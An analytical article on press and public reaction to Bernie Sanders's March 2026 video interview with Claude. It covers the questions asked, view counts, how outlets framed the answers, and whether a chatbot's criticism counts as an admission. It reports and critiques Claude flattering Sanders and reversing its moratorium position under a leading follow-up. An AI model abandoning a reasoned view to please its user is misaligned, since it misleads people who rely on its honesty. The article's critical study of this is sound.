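# Media and public reaction to Bernie Sanders's video interview with Claude, March 2026

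## What Sanders asked and what Claude answered

On 19 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, posted a nine-minute video in which he interviews Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Sanders asked what personal data companies collect, why they collect it, how this affects elections, whether anyone can trust AI companies with private information, and whether the country should stop building the data centers that AI runs on. Claude's answers were mostly grim. The video drew millions of views and started a long argument about what, if anything, it means for a chatbot to warn the public about the AI industry.

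Sanders, who was 84, caucuses with the Democrats and twice ran for their presidential nomination. He has spoken for decades about the wealth and political power of billionaires. Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude, charges businesses that build it into their own software, and describes AI safety as part of its mission.

Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* reprints the text Sanders posted with the video. He wrote that he had spoken to "Anthropic's AI agent Claude" about the mass collection of personal data and the violation of privacy rights. He described what "an AI agent says about the dangers of AI" as "shocking" and added that it "should wake us up." The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* quotes the same sentence from his X account, and Aiello (2026), in Inc.'s *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back*, quotes it from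 the YouTube caption.

The word "agent" annoyed people who follow the field. An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps; it might search the web, edit files and send messages before it reports back. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* and Gizmodo both pointed out that Sanders was talking to a chatbot, which answers a user in conversation. They are right about this interview, though Anthropic also sells agents that run on Claude. The mistake matters mainly because "agent" suggests a system that investigated, and none of the published accounts describes Claude looking anything up during the interview.

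Claude, a large language model, produced its answers by predicting text. Such a model takes the whole conversation so far, split into short fragments called tokens, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, then train it further toward answers that people judge helpful. A model built this way has no access to its maker's files, so an answer about what AI companies do with data comes largely from what people had already written on the subject. Because each prediction depends on the whole conversation, anything in it can shift the answer, including the user's name and any instructions placed before the first question.

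### The interview

Sanders sits at one end of a long, glossy conference table in a dark room, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand. Carvão (2026), in *AI, Democracy And The Politics Of The Kitchen Table*, observes that the phone is where a person would normally be. Claude replies in a synthetic female voice, which Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle*, calls "mellifluous". Aiello heard a young woman with slight vocal fry, a low creak in the voice. Slightly sinister music plays in the background. The arrangement reminded several viewers of a congressional hearing with the phone as the witness, and Sanders's slow, formal delivery adds to that impression.

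In the transcription given by RedState's *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026), Sanders opens with "Claude, this is Senator Bernie Sanders" and asks how much of the information that AI collects is being used and what about its collection "would surprise the American people." Claude replies that companies collect data "from everywhere," including browsing history, location, purchases, searches, and "even how long you pause on a web page," then feed it into AI systems that build detailed profiles. Sanders had described AI as collecting the data, but Claude attributes the collection to unnamed companies. Nobody on screen remarks on the change, and the rest of the interview mixes the two descriptions.

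Claude adds that Americans agree to terms of service without reading them and, as IBTimes UK quotes it, "have no idea" that companies combine their data from thousands of sources. The resulting profiles help determine which advertisements people see, what prices shops show them and what appears at the top of their social media feeds.

Sanders asks why companies collect all this data, suggesting that most Americans already know. "Money, Senator," Claude answers. "It's fundamentally about profit." The Daily Dot reported that Sanders chuckled. Claude describes targeted advertising and companies that charge different people different prices for the same product. Without being asked about politics, it adds that political campaigns use the same data and AI to find out "which messages will work on you specifically." Data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal data and usually have no direct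 dealings with the people it describes, trade in information about millions of Americans without their knowledge.

Sanders asks Claude to say more about democracy. Claude answers by discussing micro-targeting, the tailoring of political messages to small groups or even single voters, which it says AI profiling allows on an unprecedented scale. It says a campaign could identify people by their financial anxiety, distrust of institutions or social isolation and send each of them a message that is designed to work on that weakness and that no one else sees. In Claude's example, one voter sees a message about protecting jobs while another sees one that stokes fear of immigration, and the two end up "living in different information worlds." More generally, it says, companies and governments that hold detailed profiles of millions of people have power over them, which makes privacy "a democracy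 issue." Claude then compliments Sanders, saying, "That's why I think your focus on this is so important, Senator."

Sanders then notes how much faith some people place in chatbots and asks how the public can rely on AI companies to protect privacy when those companies make money from personal information. This is a leading question, since its wording assumes or suggests the answer. Claude repeats the premise in stronger terms, describing companies "whose entire business model depends on extracting value from your personal data," and concludes, "How do you trust that? You really can't." The Mary Sue's *‘You really can’t’* took its headline from the last three words. Having accepted the premise, Claude could hardly have reached a different conclusion, but the premise fits advertising firms better than it fits Anthropic, which makes its money from subscriptions and usage fees.

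### The moratorium exchange

Claude disagreed with Sanders only once in the video, after agreeing with the view implied by each earlier question. Near the end, Sanders asked whether a moratorium on building new AI data centers, which he advocates, would be a wise way to give lawmakers time to write rules on safety and privacy.

Claude called a moratorium "a really tough question" with "real tradeoffs." It first said that a halt would allow time for privacy protection, transparency requirements and ways of holding companies accountable. But it thought a "more targeted approach might be stronger." Congress could require explicit consent before companies collect data, limit what they may use for training, give people the right to see and delete their information, and make companies disclose what they do with it. Claude said this would protect privacy without "freezing innovation."

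In this first answer, Claude argued in part against a stronger measure than the one Sanders had proposed, a point commentators mostly overlooked. Claude contrasted its targeted rules with a pause on "all AI development," but Sanders had proposed a halt only on new data center construction. Under that halt, companies could keep training and selling models using the data centers they already have.

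Sanders did not take that up. He said Claude "may be right" that targeted rules would be the better approach, but argued that they would never pass, because AI companies are "pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into the political process" to stop such safeguards. "It ain't going to happen," he said, and asked whether, "given that reality," a moratorium made sense. PolitiQuote's *Bernie Sanders*, part of an automatic index of politicians' statements on video, places the remark about seven and a half minutes in.

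"You're absolutely right, Senator," Claude replied. "I was being naive about the political reality." It said that waiting for the right safeguards was unrealistic when companies were spending so much to block them, and that delay would only let the companies entrench their power and collect more data. Claude had just treated the moratorium as the weaker option, but now called it "a pragmatic response to that problem" that would give lawmakers "actual leverage to demand real protections" before the companies could expand further. Without that pressure, it agreed, "the safeguards won't happen."

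Accounts of this moment tend to describe Sanders as harsher than he was. Techdirt, which prints the exchange at length, also says he told Claude it was being naive, but only Claude used that word in the exchange. Sanders granted the merits of Claude's answer, added a claim about what Congress would do, and asked again with that claim built into the question.

As a piece of argument, the second answer is defensible up to a point. Claude had compared two policies by how well they would work, and Sanders supplied a reason to think that one of them was out of reach, which can quite properly change a recommendation. His reason had some basis, too. IBTimes UK points out that in August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, announced $100 million for a political action committee that opposes strict AI regulation, and that Meta set aside tens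 of millions for a similar one. (Those two sums come to something over $100 million, so "hundreds of millions" would need other donors or later money.)

The objection has a weakness. If industry money can stop Congress from passing privacy rules, it could presumably also stop a moratorium, which threatens the companies' plans more directly. One could answer that a moratorium is easier to explain to voters, or that local anger about electricity bills gives it support that data-deletion rights lack. Claude made neither argument in the reply as the outlets quote it. It accepted Sanders's figure and forecast, dropped the tradeoffs it had named a minute before, and criticized itself unprompted. The main dispute over the video became whether Claude was reasoning or just being agreeable.

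### Sanders on AI before the video

Claude arrived at a position that Sanders had held for months, in nearly the same words. On 6 October 2025, his staff on the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, where he is the senior minority member, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). They warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* reports that the staff's method included asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to predict the effect on particular industries. Sanders's side had therefore already used a chatbot's output to support a public warning about AI before the interview with Claude.

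Sanders called for the data center moratorium on 16 December 2025, and E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. He said a halt would give "democracy a chance to catch up." According to Common Dreams, his announcement cited the threat to workers' economic power, the growing number of children who get emotional support from AI instead of from people, and the speed of AI development.

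Sanders had also been talking to researchers. Gizmodo names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jeffrey Ladish, all known for warning that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control. An earlier video of Sanders and Ladish discussing the threat of superhuman AI also went viral, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2026 Sanders went to California and met executives whom he declined to name. Afterwards, at a Stanford University event that San José Spotlight dates to 20 February, he told students that Congress and the public were unprepared for "the tsunami that is coming." Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders repeated the call for a moratorium there, and that Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley who shared the stage, did not support one. Khanna preferred to "steer" the growth of data centers with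 requirements on renewable energy and water use.

Three days later Denver announced a moratorium of its own. Sanders said in a statement from his office that only a few months earlier people had treated his proposal as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea." He endorsed the local worries about land, water and electricity, then returned to the subject of jobs.

Jobs dominate nearly everything Sanders is on record as saying about AI in those months. Loneliness comes up much less, and privacy hardly at all. In the video, however, he asked about personal data for most of nine minutes, and the moratorium came up at the end as a way to force privacy law through Congress. It may have come up because he was about to propose it as legislation. On 25 March, six days after he posted the video, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to impose a national moratorium,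 the policy Claude had ended up endorsing. Marx (2026) explains in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* that the bill would ban construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, it would also bar exports of AI computing equipment to countries without safeguards of their own.

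### What Sanders has not published

Sanders has released the nine-minute video but not a full recording, so nobody outside his team can tell whether he asked Claude other questions, asked a question several times and kept the best reply, or trimmed the answers.

Sanders has not released any prompts that may have preceded the interview. Priming, or giving a model text before a conversation to shape its later answers, does not show on screen. Techdirt found no sign of it in the video but stressed that no one knows what the senator's staff did beforehand. Its writer, Mike Masnick, had just shown how easily priming works. He told Claude that he was writing an article about how silly the Sanders interview was, then interviewed it and got answers that made the Sanders interview look silly.

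The settings are also unknown, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user says anything) and any preferences stored in the account. Aiello reports that some Reddit users faulted Sanders for using Sonnet, a cheaper and faster version of Claude, instead of Opus, the most powerful one. Others thought no hidden preparation was necessary, since he gives his name and office in his first sentence and such models train on text that contains many of his views. Anyone can copy his introduction, but they would have to guess the rest of the context. A person who asks Claude the same questions today would therefore have a similar conversation but couldn't tell how closely it matched his.

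## How many people the video reached

Five days after Sanders posted the video, it had about 2.6 million views on YouTube, according to Aiello's 24 March article for Inc. This is the most reliable of the early counts because it includes both a date and a platform.

| Date | Reported views | Platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably 21 March | "nearly two million," reached "in a day" | YouTube | Cora7 |
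| 23 March | over 2 million | Not named | Techdirt |
| 24 March | about 2.6 million | YouTube | Aiello |

The first row is the least reliable. An AI assistant that runs on Claude drafted the post on the blog Cora7, and Mike Bailey, who works with the assistant, reviewed it. The post is undated, but it describes a Saturday evening spent looking into a video that had appeared "this week," which suggests 21 March, about two days after the video came out. The count may have come close to two million within 24 hours, or Bailey and the assistant may have seen that number on Saturday and loosely called the longer period a day.

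Techdirt doesn't name a platform for its figure of "over two million", and Sanders posted the video on both YouTube and X. The figure is consistent with YouTube, since it falls between the other two, but it could also be from X.

Old view counts also reappear under later dates. On 1 April a personal blog reprinted Aiello's article in full, including its statement that the video "currently" had about 2.6 million views. A reader could easily mistake this for an April figure and conclude that people had stopped watching a week earlier.

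### How quickly the views came

Neither IBTimes UK nor The Daily Dot gives the hour at which Sanders posted the video, so any hourly average is an estimate. If he posted it at noon on Thursday 19 March and Aiello checked the counter at noon on Tuesday 24 March, the video got 2.6 million views in 120 hours, an average of about 21,700 an hour.

The average combines a fast first day with a much slower period afterward. If Cora7 is literally right, the video gained about 83,000 views an hour on its first day. The remaining 600,000 or so arrived over the next 96 hours at about 6,000 an hour, less than a tenth of the first-day rate. Moving the posting time six hours in either direction puts the later rate between 5,900 and 6,700 an hour.

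The looser reading gives a gentler slope. If the counter stood near two million at eight on Saturday evening, 56 hours after posting, the early pace was about 36,000 an hour and the later one about 9,400. On both readings roughly three quarters of the first five days' views came before the weekend was over. (All of this leans on one undated blog post. Without it there is only the average.)

If that is roughly right, most of the early audience watched before the longer criticisms came out. Techdirt published its attack on the Monday, and Aiello's account of the arguments on Reddit followed a day later. Some early viewers will have seen skeptical replies on X or read RedState, which mocked the video on 20 March, but a large share probably saw Claude's answers with no commentary except Sanders's caption, which called them shocking.

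### What counts as a view

YouTube and X count different events as views. A YouTube view is meant to be a play that a person chose to start. The company tries to filter out automated traffic but doesn't publish its full rule for ordinary videos, so outsiders can't say exactly how many seconds of this one a person had to watch for it to count. Viewers don't need an account. One person who commented on the video in April mentioned watching it on YouTube without signing in, and that play could still count.

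The view count under a post on X is the number of times the post appeared on a logged-in user's screen, including when the user scrolled past without playing the video. X counts video plays separately, but a play requires only about two seconds of viewing, which would cover little more than Sanders's greeting.

Adding a YouTube count to an X count gives a total with no clear meaning, because it mixes people who pressed play with people who scrolled past without noticing the video. It also counts twice anyone who saw the post on X and later watched on YouTube. Even a single platform's count measures views rather than people, since one person can watch several times. Cora7's assistant and Bailey downloaded and transcribed the video, and Techdirt's writer quoted long passages of it, so they probably all played it more than once.

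The view count can also understate the video's reach. A lecturer who shows the video to a class adds one view, and a person who reads Claude's answers in an article or sees a screenshot shared as a joke adds none. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many people heard that a chatbot had warned a senator about AI. Even if each of the 2.6 million YouTube views had come from a different American, fewer than one American in a hundred would have watched the video there by 24 March.

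YouTube shows a channel's owner how long viewers stay and where they leave, so Sanders's staff can see how much of the video people watched, but the public can't. This matters more here than it would for most political videos because anyone who left after five minutes missed the moratorium exchange, the part critics later argued about most.

The view count also doesn't show whether viewers were persuaded, since YouTube counts a viewer who came away alarmed about data brokers the same way as one who doubted Claude's answers. *Bernie Sanders, "I spoke to AI agent Claude"* (2026), a post on Writing, Rhetoric, and AI, the website of a course at Eastern Michigan University, records that its writer opened the video on 20 March. The writer was interested in how Sanders seemed able to "steer the chatbot" toward his views, and suggested further research on AI and political propaganda. On Vox Populi,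 which reshared the video on 23 March, one reader was glad that Sanders was asking hard questions but did not trust the answers.

### Was that a lot?

The video's reach is hard to compare with that of Sanders's other videos about AI because viewing figures for those are hard to find. Gizmodo, for example, mentions his earlier discussion with AI researchers but doesn't say how many people watched it.

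Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign provides a rough comparison. In mid-March 2020, as the pandemic shut down rallies, the campaign held three online events in three days. Its press release, *Bernie 2020 Digital Rally, Fireside Chat, and Pre-Debate Program* (2020), put their combined audience at 5.3 million views, or a little under 1.8 million each. The Claude video passed that average within five days, even though Sanders was not running for president this time. But the campaign was promoting its digital reach and had reason to count generously, and livestreams gather viewers differently from a short video that people can share.

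The same campaign also shows how large his online audience could get. Tubefilter's *Bernie Sanders Captures Commanding Social Video Lead Among Democratic Hopefuls* (2020) reports that Tubular Labs, a video analytics firm, counted 707 million views of videos about him between 1 January and 25 February 2020, or over 12 million a day. The total covers an unknown number of videos on four platforms at the height of a primary race, so it isn't a benchmark for a single video, but a few million views was not new for Sanders.

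Other public warnings about AI have drawn audiences of widely varying size. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a post by Jacob Coxon had passed 100 million views within days, and compared it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, a month before the Sanders video, drew about a million in 48 hours. In raw views, the Sanders video did better than Sharma's post but had fewer than Leike's and far fewer than Coxon's.

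The raw counts overstate the posts' audience relative to the video's. Leike and Sharma posted on X, where a glance counts as a view, while Sanders's 2.6 million views were plays of a nine-minute video. Sanders may well have held more attention than Leike, even though his count was less than half of Leike's, but that can't be checked without knowing how long people watched. The gap between Sanders and Coxon is probably too wide to be explained by the difference in counting.

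### Where the video went next

People kept sharing the video after the first rush. On 10 April the security expert Bruce Schneier posted it on his widely read blog with a single approving sentence (Schneier, 2026, *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*), and his readers argued about it in the comments until at least 13 April. On 8 May, seven weeks after the video was news, Carvão opened an opinion piece on AI and democracy by describing its scene at the conference table.

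Reposts like these can add to the original view count. A blog that embeds a YouTube video uses YouTube's own player, so when a reader presses play, the view normally counts toward the original video's total. Views of a newly uploaded copy are counted separately.

On November 17, Peter Sinclair, who makes videos about climate change, embedded a video of a conversation between Sanders and Claude on his blog. His post, *Bernie Sanders Quizzes Claude on AI, Privacy, and Security* (Sinclair, 2026), does not say when the conversation took place. YouTube gives every upload its own eleven-character identifier. The one in Sinclair's post begins with 82Xv, while the one the Eastern Michigan course site recorded in March begins with h3At. Renaming a video does not change its identifier, so Sinclair embedded a different upload.

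It could still be the same interview. Sinclair quotes one question from it, in which Sanders asks whether there is "anything else" Americans should understand about "the threat of AI." The March exchanges that Techdirt, Aiello and IBTimes UK print do not include that question, but none of the three prints the whole interview. Cora7 counted eight exchanges in the March video, while the press accounts together cover about six. The lobbying remark comes only about seven and a half minutes in, so Sanders had time for another question after Claude's reply, and interviewers ask whether there is "anything else" when wrapping up.

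A retitled version of the video on Sanders's own channel makes its views slightly harder to count. ChatYT's *Bernie vs. Claude*, an undated page from a service that summarizes YouTube videos, describes a video of 9 minutes and 18 seconds under that title. The summary covers data collection, tailored political messages and a halt to data centers, so the video is almost certainly the March interview. Sanders's staff may have changed the title from "I spoke to AI agent Claude" or uploaded the video a second time. The page also displays "2.7K views" beside an estimated reading time, so the figure most likely counts readers of the summary.

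Alternatively, Sanders may have interviewed Claude a second time. Sinclair's title adds security to the subjects, and by late 2026 Sanders was making a much broader argument about AI than he had in March. Curtis (2026) reported in *Old Man Yells at Claude. And Everything Else*, published on the conservative site Townhall on 3 December, that Sanders had declared AI a national emergency. A second interview is therefore plausible, but it would presumably have prompted more articles, and Sinclair neither links to any nor calls the conversation a sequel. A new upload of the March interview seems more likely.

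If the video is the March interview, the original's view count leaves out some later viewers, who watched a copy. If it is a new interview, its views don't belong in the March figures. Curtis's headline reused a joke that RedState had made almost nine months earlier, the day after Sanders posted the March interview.

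## How news outlets presented a chatbot's warning about its own industry

RedState and Curtis wrote headlines that portrayed Sanders as an old man yelling at a machine. Other outlets focused on what the machine said. The Mary Sue presented Claude as telling a senator that AI can't be trusted with data, and IBTimes UK presented it as conceding a point about lobbying money. They all described the same nine minutes of video, often with the same quotations, but differed in whom they treated as the speaker, which verb they chose, what they put first and what they warned readers about.

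When a reporter writes that somebody "admitted" something, readers assume that it is true, that the speaker already knew it and that saying it was embarrassing. "Told" doesn't imply the embarrassment. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI, privacy* uses "repeat", which implies that somebody else raised the concerns first.

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Headline | Source of the claims, as presented | Verbs for Claude | Warning that chatbots tend to agree |
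|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK (Britain) | Undated, probably before 25 March | "Claude concedes Big Tech money makes AI safeguards unrealistic, backs moratorium" (photo caption) | Sanders, with Claude coming round to his view | "acknowledged", "concedes" | Tenth of twelve paragraphs |
| The Mary Sue (US) | Undated | "Claude tells Sen. Bernie Sanders that AI can't be trusted with data" | Claude | "tells", "pointed out", "emphasized" | None |
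| The Daily Dot (US) | Undated, probably within a week of the video | "Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI, privacy…" | Earlier human warnings | "repeat", "echoed", "regurgitates" | Second paragraph |
| Gizmodo (US) | 20 March | "Hey Bernie, That's a Not an AI Agent" | Common knowledge, which Sanders affirms | "told", "cop to" | Third sentence |
| RedState (US) | 20 March | "'Old Man Yells at Claude': Sanders Uses Chatbot to Warn About Chatbots" | Familiar arguments, polished by Claude | "responds" | After "Money, Senator", then throughout |
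| Techdirt (US) | 23 March | "…It Has No Secrets. It Just Agrees With You." | Sanders's own questions | "folded", "caves" | Headline |
| Inc. (US) | 24 March | *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* | Claude, with Reddit users as critics | "discuss" | Line below the headline |

(The stray "a" in Gizmodo's headline is Gizmodo's own. The date for IBTimes UK is a guess from its last paragraphs, which treat Sanders's formal push for a moratorium as still to come.)

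Six of the seven outlets are American, so the table can't show how any other country received the video. British coverage varied. Hayward's essay in the New Statesman (2026), a London political magazine, treated the interview as political theatre, while IBTimes UK reported it as news about a machine that had changed its position. An outlet's nationality also doesn't reliably indicate where its writers are based. Vanessa Esguerra wrote the article for The Mary Sue, an American site, but her biography suggests she works in Metro Manila.

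Readers who skimmed these articles would get very different ideas of what a chatbot is, depending on the outlet. Techdirt's headline says that Claude agrees with people. Inc. introduces the term "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, in the line below its headline. IBTimes UK reports that some observers thought Claude had merely yielded to pressure, but only after covering the whole moratorium exchange, super PACs and voter profiling, while Esguerra never raises the possibility.

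### The machine admits

IBTimes UK came closest to reporting a confession. It put the moratorium exchange under the heading "When the AI Changed Its Mind" and called Claude's reply "notable." It then observed that the exchange matched, "almost word for word," what Sanders had argued in the Senate for months. It left this without comment, which is strange because the match supports the conclusion only if Claude reached it independently instead of repeating Sanders's argument. The observation appeared between Claude's concession and a list of real industry donations, where most readers would probably take it as corroboration.

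IBTimes UK used Claude's reply, "You're absolutely right, Senator," as a caption about Big Tech's power to block regulation. Techdirt used the same reply as its main evidence for the opposing view, with Mike Masnick writing that Claude had "immediately folded." Both descriptions of the event are correct, and the words alone don't show which interpretation is right.

Esguerra avoided the problem by leaving out half of the exchange. She wrote that Sanders made his case for a moratorium and Claude "agreed with Sanders' argument," but didn't mention that Claude had preferred targeted rules a minute earlier. Her readers therefore don't learn that Claude differed from Sanders once, or how easily it changed its position.

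Her article also shows how a chatbot's claims can turn into a reporter's. She calls the conversation "honest yet unsettling," then carries on from Claude's answers in her own voice. She adds the case of Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters, and states as fact that there are no sufficient protections against AI. By the end it takes some care to work out which claims are Claude's and which are hers. (Under a heading that tells readers not to vent to AI, her last sentence advises them to treat chatbots as a "secret diary". A "not" has evidently gone missing.)

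### The senator performs, or the senator is mistaken

The Daily Dot called the video a "political ad", though it didn't report that anyone had paid to run it. In its account, Sanders used Claude to deliver his message. RedState described him opening the conversation as if he were chairing a hearing and C-SPAN, the channel that broadcasts Congress, were about to cut in. Hayward argued that Sanders knows tech billionaires make good political targets, and that AI could radicalize people with college degrees who now compete with machine output. On that view, Sanders used Claude as a prop in a video that was really about those voters.

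Calling something a performance doesn't show that what was said in it is false. Senators also stage committee hearings, preparing their questions with the cameras in mind, and still get true and useful answers from witnesses.

Techdirt argued instead that Sanders didn't understand what he was talking to. Masnick compared Sanders's use of "agent" to a senator calling the internet "the email" while holding hearings on technology policy. He thought Sanders's larger error was assuming that a chatbot's answers reveal anything about the companies that make chatbots.

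RedState makes two accusations that don't fit together easily. It first describes Sanders arranging a scene, then warns that people who regulate AI might misunderstand it. Sanders may have known that Claude would echo him and used it because that makes good video, in which case he was performing but wasn't fooled. If he really thought he had extracted a secret, the staging was sincere. He could also have staged a scene that he believed in, but nothing he has published shows which it was. He called Claude's answers "shocking", which is consistent with either explanation.

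Gizmodo's article doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. It opened by hoping that Sanders wasn't about to get "one-shotted", internet slang for having one's judgment overwhelmed by a single exposure to something, and it corrected his terminology, but then it took his side. It wrote that Claude said nothing groundbreaking, but that the data collection is real, that hardly anyone else in his party is leading on AI, and that someone needs to.

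Carvão's opening scene describes "the strange intimacy of a human speaking to a machine", with Sanders asking questions on behalf of his constituents. It portrays no one as confessing or making a mistake. Schneier wrote only that Claude is "actually pretty good on the issues," as one might say of a well-read columnist. That seems the most sensible way to take the video, but it is easier for a security expert like Schneier, who knows the subject well enough to judge the answers. Most viewers don't, so they have to decide how far to trust Claude, and the idea that it was admitting something gives them a reason to trust it.

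### Why an admission would count for more

Masnick put the implied message of the video as "even the AI itself admits" that the companies are behaving terribly. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People deserve extra credence when they say something that harms their own interests.
2. Claude is an AI company's product, and it criticized AI companies.
3. So Claude's criticism deserves extra credence.

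The principle in the first line is sound for people, within limits. American federal courts apply a version of it. They normally exclude hearsay, but a judge can admit an out-of-court statement from someone who is unavailable to testify if it exposed them to such a risk of a lawsuit, prosecution or financial loss that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The rule is based on a guess that people lie to help themselves far more often than to hurt themselves.

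An example shows where the extra credence comes from. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies can't be trusted with personal data. An executive at one of them would seldom say so in public, perhaps one time in ten if it's true and one time in two hundred if it's false. The statement is then twenty times more likely if it's true, so hearing it should raise the viewer's estimate to about 95%.

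Now suppose that a chatbot, asked a leading question, would say the same thing 95 times in a hundred if it's true and 90 times in a hundred if it's false. The statement is then only about 1.06 times likelier if it's true, so a viewer who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it about 51% likely. These numbers are invented and don't measure how readily Claude adapts to its user. But the example shows that a confession is informative when the speaker would very rarely make it if it were false. Normally, that requires a speaker who knows whether the claim is true and loses something by making it.

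### Who was confessing to what

Claude blamed unnamed companies. In the exchanges the outlets quote, it never says that it or Anthropic collects data, and the only failing it admits is its own naivety about Congress.

The idea that Claude had confessed came from retellings of the interview. Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company, wrote on X that Claude "admits" to Sanders that it is collecting data on a huge scale. Gizmodo embedded his post and said in its own words that Claude will "cop to collecting massive amounts of data" if it thinks Sanders is asking. The Mary Sue's headline made a similar change. It has Claude saying that AI can't be trusted, when Claude had said that people can't trust companies that depend on personal data for their income.

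Many listeners took Claude's description of software that profiles shoppers as a description of itself. The mistake is easy to make because "AI" covers both that software and the chatbot that answered Sanders. A program that predicts which advertisement someone will click on and a chatbot that writes paragraphs may have no more in common than two products that both run on electricity.

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms so that it would train its models on people's conversations with Claude unless they opted out. This would have been an obvious answer to Sanders's opening question, about how much of the information AI collects is being used, but none of the published exchanges contains it. The disclosure would have been unflattering to Anthropic, easy to check, and something viewers could act on. It wouldn't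 have been a leak, since Anthropic had changed the terms openly, if quietly.

### What Claude knows

Whistleblowers are valuable because they have inside access. Someone who worked at a data broker can say which files the company bought, who approved the purchase and where the emails are. Much of what Claude had read about the data trade came from journalists, academics and campaigners who were also outsiders.

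Outlets with little else in common agreed that Claude had revealed no secrets. The Daily Dot said that Claude had listed facts that were public before generative AI. RedState wrote that the chatbot "did not discover anything." Gizmodo defended Sanders but said that he had not gotten Claude to reveal Anthropic's secrets. None of them identified any new claims in the video.

A language model could in principle reveal a secret. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, so one trained on confidential documents might repeat part of them. But models also produce convincing passages that match no document, and a listener can't tell the difference. Somebody would have to find the original document to confirm the secret, and the evidence would then be that document rather than the model's output.

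Developers commonly teach a chatbot about itself and the company that makes it, so part of what Claude can say about Anthropic is what Anthropic chose to teach it, which may reflect how the company wants to appear. In Masnick's interview for Techdirt, Claude spoke much more favorably of Anthropic than it had in the Sanders interview. It pointed to Anthropic's published privacy policy and said that lumping the company in with data brokers was like criticizing a local library for knowing what people read.

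Masnick had primed Claude, so his interview isn't a fair sample of its opinions, but it does make it harder to treat Claude's answers to Sanders as an admission. The usual rule for witnesses is meant for speakers whose motives consistently push them to protect themselves. It gives more weight to damaging statements and less to self-serving ones, which would mean believing what Claude told Sanders and discounting what it told Masnick. But the same program produced both sets of answers in the same way, and the obvious difference between the two conversations was the person asking.

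### What Claude had to lose

Claude has no salary, shares or colleagues to alienate, and nobody can sue it. Anthropic can retrain or retire it, but nobody has suggested that it risked either here. Philosophers dispute whether Claude has interests of its own, but if it does, it's hard to see how stricter privacy laws would hurt them.

Claude is trained to give helpful answers, and people often like answers that agree with them, so the closest thing it has to a motive is to please the user. A reader on Vox Populi made roughly this point, commenting that Claude serves its creator and tries to please its customer. Telling Sanders that companies profit from personal data was a good way to please him, so Claude's criticism was in its interest, so far as it has one.

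Claude's warning might count as an admission by its maker, Anthropic, so perhaps it should be judged against Anthropic's interests. Most of what Claude said did little to harm those interests, because Anthropic doesn't make its money from advertising. Techdirt points out that the company ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of an AI company that builds advertising profiles. When Claude told Sanders that companies that make their money from personal data don't deserve trust, it was close to repeating Anthropic's sales pitch against competitors.

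AI companies also routinely warn the public about AI. One X user quoted by The Daily Dot joked that Sanders is the only politician who consistently takes those warnings at face value. An AI company that says AI could be dangerous is saying what several of its rivals say, whereas a tobacco executive who said in 1960 that cigarettes cause cancer would have broken with the industry. The AI company may even gain from the warning, because it also implies that the company's product is powerful.

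When Claude called a national moratorium on building data centers "a pragmatic response", it endorsed a policy against Anthropic's commercial interest. Anthropic runs Claude in data centers and needs more of them as its business grows, so a halt would cost it significant money. Judged by its content, this answer is the best candidate in the video for a true admission against interest. But Claude reversed its position to give this answer after the senator objected, which makes it less convincing as an admission.

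The earlier answer, in favor of targeted rules, has the reverse problem. It went against what the questioner wanted to hear, which gives it some credibility, but it was also the answer an AI company would prefer. Neither reply went against both the questioner's wishes and an AI company's, so the rule about admissions does little to support either.

Viewers can still learn a little about Anthropic from the interview. A company that wanted its chatbot to promote its interests could train it to praise the industry or change the subject, and Anthropic evidently hadn't made Claude do that reliably. But viewers can learn almost nothing about data brokers from the interview, and still need evidence that doesn't depend on what Claude said.

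### RedState's objection to the witness

The conservative site RedState argued that Sanders treated Claude's replies as "something closer to sworn testimony" than generated text. It granted that data collection raises real concerns, but said that none of them "becomes more true because Claude says it in complete sentences." Techdirt's Masnick, who wants AI companies to face scrutiny over privacy, made almost the same argument, writing that Claude is neither a whistleblower nor a witness at a congressional hearing.

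The comparison with testimony shows what the interview lacked. A witness before Congress normally has to know something about the matter, can go to prison for lying under oath, and also takes questions from the other side's members. Sanders could have supplied a little of that scrutiny by asking Claude which companies it meant, whether Anthropic was one of them, and how it knew. RedState's complaint that "no one asks the follow-up" isn't quite right, since Sanders did follow up on the moratorium. But he did so to move Claude toward his own position, and in the published exchanges he never asked it to support a claim he already liked.

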